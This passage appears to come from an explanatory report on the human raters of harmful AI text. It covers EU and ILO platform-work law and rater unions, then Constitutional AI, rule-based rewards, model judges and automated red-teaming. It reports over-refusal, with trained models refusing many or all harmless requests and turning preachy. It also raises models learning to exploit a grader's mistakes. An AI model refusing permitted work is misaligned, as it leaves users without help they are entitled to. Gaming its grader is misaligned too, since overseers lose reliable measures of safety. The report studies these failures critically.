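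The directive also covers people hired through intermediaries, who should have the same protection as those hired directly. Countries can achieve this by making the platform and the intermediary jointly liable, so that a worker could claim the full amount from either. This could help a rater at the end of a chain of subcontractors, but it would do less for one in an ordinary office, because the rules are about platforms that manage people with automated systems.

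Platforms also have health duties towards workers with an employment relationship. According to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, platforms may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on these workers or endanger their mental health, and they must take preventive measures. The recitals say that platforms should not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. That would protect raters from software that quietly stops offering work to anyone who seems fragile. It would also seem to rule out a well-meant program that watches for signs of distress and suggests a break.

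For most European raters, these rights don't yet exist in national law. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) reports that all but four of the 27 member states missed the 2 December deadline. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) had named three of the four: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About half of the others were still debating legislation. The delay matters because a directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and a worker generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

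### The new international convention

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. Governments, employers and unions all vote at the ILO's conference, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the treaty passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, whether or not the workers are employees. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the convention addresses. Most people who rate text through a platform such as Outlier or Remotasks would probably qualify if the platform uses automated decision-making to organise the work. Countries may exclude limited categories of platforms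 or workers, but must give their reasons.

Some of the convention's rules cover the same problems that former Remotasks workers complained about, missing pay and closed accounts. Countries must ensure that workers are paid what they are owed, in full and on time. A worker could also ask for a written explanation of an automated decision that cut off their access to work, and for a review, with some human involvement, of a closed account or a withheld payment.

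It is less certain to help with harmful text. Workers gain the right to leave, without undue consequences, a situation they reasonably believe presents "an imminent and serious danger to their life or health". A rater on the verge of a breakdown could rely on this, but one who is slowly getting worse after months of violent passages might struggle to show that the next passage is an imminent danger. A more general duty to prevent occupational diseases may be more useful, but each country will have to decide what that duty requires.

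Pay still depends on employment status, since only employees are guaranteed the minimum wage. Countries need only consider extending it to the self-employed.

The convention also barely covers developers. Its duties fall mainly on platforms, and it directs countries to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries. A developer that buys ratings from Outlier is the customer who requested the service, not a platform or an intermediary, so national law determines whether it is legally responsible for the raters' conditions.

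No rater can rely on the treaty yet. It binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it cannot take effect before June 2027.

### Unions and associations

In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on ChatGPT, Facebook or TikTok met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Moderators and raters in Nairobi have much in common, since the same outsourcing firm may employ both and people move between the jobs. The Data Labelers Association represents people who prepare data for AI. It campaigns against non-disclosure agreements, which also make organising harder because workers who can't discuss their jobs will struggle to compare pay or agree on demands.

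Workers' clearest legal success in Kenya so far is the ruling that Meta can be sued there. The interim orders of 2023 gave the moderators more immediate protection, but the moderators lost it on appeal. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union, a branch of the Communications Workers of America, has campaigned for people who rate Google's search results. Some of these raters' pay rose from about $10 to about $14 an hour in January 2023, which the union credits to its campaign.

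Raters classed as contractors are in a weaker position than employees because American law doesn't protect their right to form a union in the same way. In Europe, competition law can also be an obstacle, since self-employed people who agree on prices may be seen as a cartel. Under European Commission guidance cited in the directive's recitals, the ban on cartels doesn't cover collective agreements between self-employed people and platforms about working conditions. The ILO convention goes further and requires countries to respect freedom of association and collective bargaining throughout the platform economy.

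## Can AI take over the rating of harmful text?

AI has already taken over much of the rating of harmful text. Language models label passages, compare replies and write prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Developers can use the models' judgements, known as AI feedback, to train other models at a small fraction of the cost of human ratings. People still write the rules, label small sets of reference examples, rate helpfulness and check the results. Models are most reliable on plain cases such as open threats. They are less reliable on political argument, where different models can make the same mistake, and on professional advice, where they often disagree.

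### Constitutional AI

For Anthropic's early assistants, crowdworkers chose which of two replies was more harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a language model make this choice instead. They wrote two lists of 16 short principles, one for rewriting replies and one for comparing them, and called the principles a constitution. Under one principle, the model chooses the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

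In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. Software then picks a principle at random and prompts the model to criticise its reply, then to rewrite it without the harmful content. This cycle runs four times for each prompt. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app. It then wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and its rewrite advised against the idea. Finally, the researchers train a base model on the rewritten replies, mixed with helpful replies to ordinary prompts.

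The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm. Large models did about as well when they rewrote the text without criticizing it first.

The second stage replaces human raters in the preference comparisons. The newly trained model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one principle and the two replies, marked A and B. The researchers record the probability it gives to each letter. If it gives A 70 per cent, they train the reward model to predict a 70 per cent chance that A is the better reply. Bai and colleagues found that using these probabilities worked much better than recording only the winner. The rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

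The researchers also had the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. This pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent for every answer, and the assistant trained on those answers gave more extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent helped. In Bradley and Terry's formula, a 60 per cent preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a 99 per cent preference.

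Crowdworkers tested the finished models by talking to two at a time and choosing between their replies. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human feedback. The AI-feedback models almost never dodged a sensitive question and usually explained their objections. With too much training, however, they became preachy or added stock assurances that the user was valued.

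The comparison was somewhat unfair to human raters. They had labelled replies when Anthropic's instructions did not tell them to penalise evasiveness, whereas the crowdworkers who tested the models were told to prefer replies that explained the objection. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better instructions, which human raters could have followed too.

The feedback model replaced people only in judging which reply was less harmful. People had written 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and they made all 135,296 of the helpfulness comparisons. They also made about 18,000 more comparisons for the tests.

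### Breaking a policy into checkable statements

A principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024) wanted OpenAI's models to follow a more detailed policy. They had noticed that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than broad ones, so they broke the policy into statements that a grader model could mark true or false. For example, the grader judges separately whether the reply contains a short apology, declines the request, criticises the user, and provides at least part of what the user wanted.

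Rules then rank the combinations. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet telling a religious minority to leave the street, and the assistant replies that it is sorry, it can't help, and only a bigot would ask. The grader should find an apology, a refusal and a criticism of the user. Under the rules, this reply ranks below a plain refusal but well above a reply that supplies the leaflet. For a harmless request, a helpful answer ranks first and a refusal counts as a fault.

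During reinforcement learning, the software adds the result to the score from an ordinary reward model, which has learned from human ratings of helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a probability that the grader assigns, such as the probability that the reply criticises the user, and each w is a weight. Suppose the helpfulness score is 2 for the finished leaflet and 0 for a plain refusal. If the rules subtract 4 for forbidden content and add 1 for a clean refusal, the leaflet's total is −2 and the refusal's is 1, so training favours the refusal.

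To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies to each prompt: an ideal one, two with deliberate flaws and one with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the replies correctly. With about 20 weights for each type of request, the adjustment took a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers also labelled 518 replies themselves to improve the grader's instructions, and these were the only human labels made specially for this method. The largest grader, comparable to GPT-4, was right about 94 per cent of the time, but the next largest was right only 75 per cent of the time.

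For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained another model on safety ratings from people who had done similar work for months. Researchers judged the replies for the table's first two columns without knowing which model had written each one. The automatic grader judged the replies for the third column, which covers unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | Replies to unsafe prompts without forbidden content |
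|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into a single score, on which the rule-based model got 97.1 and the human-rated model 91.7. But the model with no safety training got 95.8, so a high score doesn't show that a model is safe. Most of the prompts behind the score were harmless. The rules gave a better balance than the human ratings, but with some loss of safety. On the unsafe prompts, the rule-based model produced forbidden content about 4 per cent of the time, against 0.2 per cent for the human-rated model. The difference was about fourfold when measured with two other classifiers.

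The researchers' first human-rated model refused every harmless request in the test because its reward model had been trained on too few examples of bad refusals. Only a third of the sets of replies to harmless requests included a refusal marked as bad. The researchers corrected the data by hand before training the model in the table, which still refused about 15 per cent of harmless requests. Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the grader penalises a needless refusal whenever the model produces one. They are also quicker to correct, since a better instruction to the grader applies to every reply, while human ratings made under a bad instruction may have to be thrown away.

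### Classifiers that take a written policy

An ordinary safety classifier learns one policy from thousands of labelled passages, so changing the policy can mean labelling them again. A general language model can instead receive the policy as text along with each conversation. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, used GPT-4o in this way and could switch from a policy on violence to one on misinformation by replacing that text.

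Three of Microsoft's safety experts checked the results, and their agreement with GPT-4o exceeded 0.8 on a measure called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa matters because raw agreement can mislead when most text is harmless. If a person and a model each call 90 per cent of replies safe, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance. Agreement on 91 per cent then gives a kappa of only 0.5. A kappa above 0.8 is therefore good, though experts who work for the company that designed the test are not an independent check.

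*SAGE* also automates red-teaming. One model writes opening requests, another plays users with 32 different personalities, and GPT-4o judges the conversations, so the only text about harm that people had to write was the policy. Across 6,300 conversations, the researchers found that harmful replies became more common as conversations went on, which a test of single prompts would have missed.

Even when a model does the rating, however, people still read some of the output. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model grade more than 20,000 replies for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, but they read some themselves to understand the results, and report that this exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

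### Human and model labels for hate speech

The most direct recent comparison of human and model labels, from April 2026, uses German TikTok comments about immigration. Hakimi and colleagues wanted to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. They sorted the comments by machine before six crowdworkers read any. The crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

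The researchers then trained four types of small classifier on each set of labels. Several people had labelled another 1,200 comments. The researchers tested the classifiers on about 1,020 of these and used the rest to decide when to stop training. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1, and both missed hostility and false alarms lower it.

| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Cost | Scores of the four classifiers |
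|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.724–0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.718–0.771 |

Classifiers trained on equal numbers of human and GPT-5.2 labels performed similarly. When trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels, three of the four classifiers did better than with the human labels, and the fourth did slightly worse. The model's main advantage was therefore that it could label many more comments for less money.

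Hakimi and colleagues probably overestimated the cost of the human training labels. They divided the total cost evenly among all the comments, but only one person read each training comment, while three or six people read each of the 1,200 evaluation comments. More than half of the judgements were for the evaluation set. If every judgement cost the same, the training labels cost less than $200, which is still about seven times the price of GPT-5.2's much larger set.

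The crowdworkers did not agree closely with each other either, scoring between 0.43 and 0.49 on a measure similar to kappa. An expert who relabelled 120 of the comments agreed with the crowdworkers' majority verdict on 88 per cent of them, so the majority was a reasonable but imperfect standard.

GPT-5.2 tended to mistake criticism of policy for hostility. It labelled 30 per cent of the comments hostile when the researchers asked it a single question covering everything, and 22 per cent when they asked two. With the single question, it labelled comments about welfare and competition for jobs hostile 29 percentage points more often than people did, and splitting the question almost closed the gap. But it still labelled comments about border control hostile 49 points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5, an open model, did so 55 points more often. A classifier trained on such labels might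 delete a demand for stricter border checks as hate speech. The comments about border control were too few to affect the overall scores much, so a developer who looked only at those scores would miss the problem.

The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels made between 11 and 30 per cent of their errors with a confidence above 90 per cent, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for classifiers trained on human labels. If a company sends only the uncertain cases to human reviewers, the reviewers will never see these confident mistakes.

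### How consistent are model judges?

A model that judges safety should give the same verdict on a reply and its translation. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether six models do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini wrote replies to 356 requests. Some concerned violence, self-harm or crime, and the others asked for advice or decisions in regulated fields such as finance. The researchers translated each exchange into five languages and asked all six models whether the reply was safe.

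On the first group of requests, four of the six judges scored at least 0.75 for consistency across languages, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. None scored above 0.58 on advice and decisions. One judge, Command A, gave matching verdicts 99 per cent of the time but scored 0.09, because it called nearly everything safe. GPT-4o mini gave all of its own replies the same verdict.

The judges also disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges were more lenient. This disagreement reflects different views of policy as much as mistakes, and the judges had no detailed policy to settle it. The study had no human verdicts, so it shows how consistent the judges were but not which were right. Most of them were also small or inexpensive models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

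Models agree with people much more closely when both follow the same written guidelines and choose only between safe and unsafe. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model judges graded how harmful 80 samples were and agreed with three people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. Eighty samples are too few to reveal a fault that affects only one subject, such as GPT-5.2's fault with border control.

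### What developers still ask people to do

Leading developers use both people and models. Anthropic still hires people to compare replies, evaluate safety and attack its models. Its contracts with work platforms include standards for workers' wellness, according to a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies. The Claude Opus 5 system card, from July 2026, also has a section on crowd workers. In September 2026, OpenAI was still using hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies as part of Project Lily.

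Reflection describes the division of work in more detail in its November 2026 report on Beam. To produce examples for safety training, a model receives the company's written policy with each request and writes several answers, along with its reasoning. A model judge discards the answers that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Another model rewrites the reasoning to remove recitations of the policy. Beam is then trained on the examples without the policy, so it has to learn the principles instead of looking them up.

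In the reinforcement learning that follows, a model judge supplies the reward. It passes answers to harmless requests, and it passes replies to harmful ones if they refuse or steer the user towards something safer. The judge gets more information than the model it is judging. For example, if an attacker has disguised a request, the judge is also told what the attacker wanted.

People still supply some of the hardest material. Reflection buys human-selected examples and human-written attacks, and its staff and outside testers also try to make the model fail.

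Over-refusal persisted when a model judge replaced human raters. During this reinforcement learning, the safety model became 8.3 per cent more successful at refusing harmful requests but 10.5 per cent less likely to answer harmless ones. The training used five harmful requests for every harmless one, which may partly explain the drop in answers. A later stage combined the safety model with one trained for other skills. This reversed most of the drop, but also more than half of the gain in refusals. The finished Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

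### Less exposure, but fewer independent checks

The strongest reason to use AI feedback is that people read less abuse. At two minutes each, human raters would have needed about 6,100 hours to judge the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in the constitutional AI project. Nobody has measured how much this benefits raters, but it spares them any harm that reading would have caused.

Models also apply a rule more uniformly than a changing group of tired people, but this can make their mistakes harder to remove. A majority vote removes most mistakes that people make independently, but a model that mislabels comments because it reacts to certain words will usually repeat the same mistakes every time. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 made the same mistake about border control.

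Some of these mistakes may come from people. A model judge has learned from web text and often from earlier raters, so it could pass their prejudices on to every model it helps to train. Mu and colleagues warn that moving feedback from people to models may magnify such biases. Bai and colleagues welcome the prospect of sparing people the "rather unsavory work" of red-teaming, but note that developers could then more easily release models that people have not thoroughly observed.

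The risk is greatest when the same model grades replies in both training and testing, because a model that has learned to exploit the grader's mistakes will also do well on the test. Mu and colleagues used their grader for both in some of their tests, so they also had researchers judge replies separately. The three models ranked in the same order on the human and automatic scores.

A small random sample is not enough for such a check. Hateful threats are so rare in ordinary traffic that 500 randomly chosen prompts would probably contain none. Checkers have to look for harmful cases deliberately, so they will still need limits and the freedom to stop.

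Raters also lose income when a model takes over their work. Nobody seems to have counted how many have lost jobs this way, but the people most at risk are probably those who sort text into categories for low pay, because that is the work models do most cheaply. Sama's raters wanted to keep such work even though it distressed them.

Developers could afford to pay the remaining human checkers far more. At the prices in the TikTok study, labeling 10,000 comments would cost $830 with human raters and about $11 with GPT-5.2. If people then checked 500 of the model's labels at ten times the usual rate, the total would be about $426, roughly half the cost of human labeling alone.
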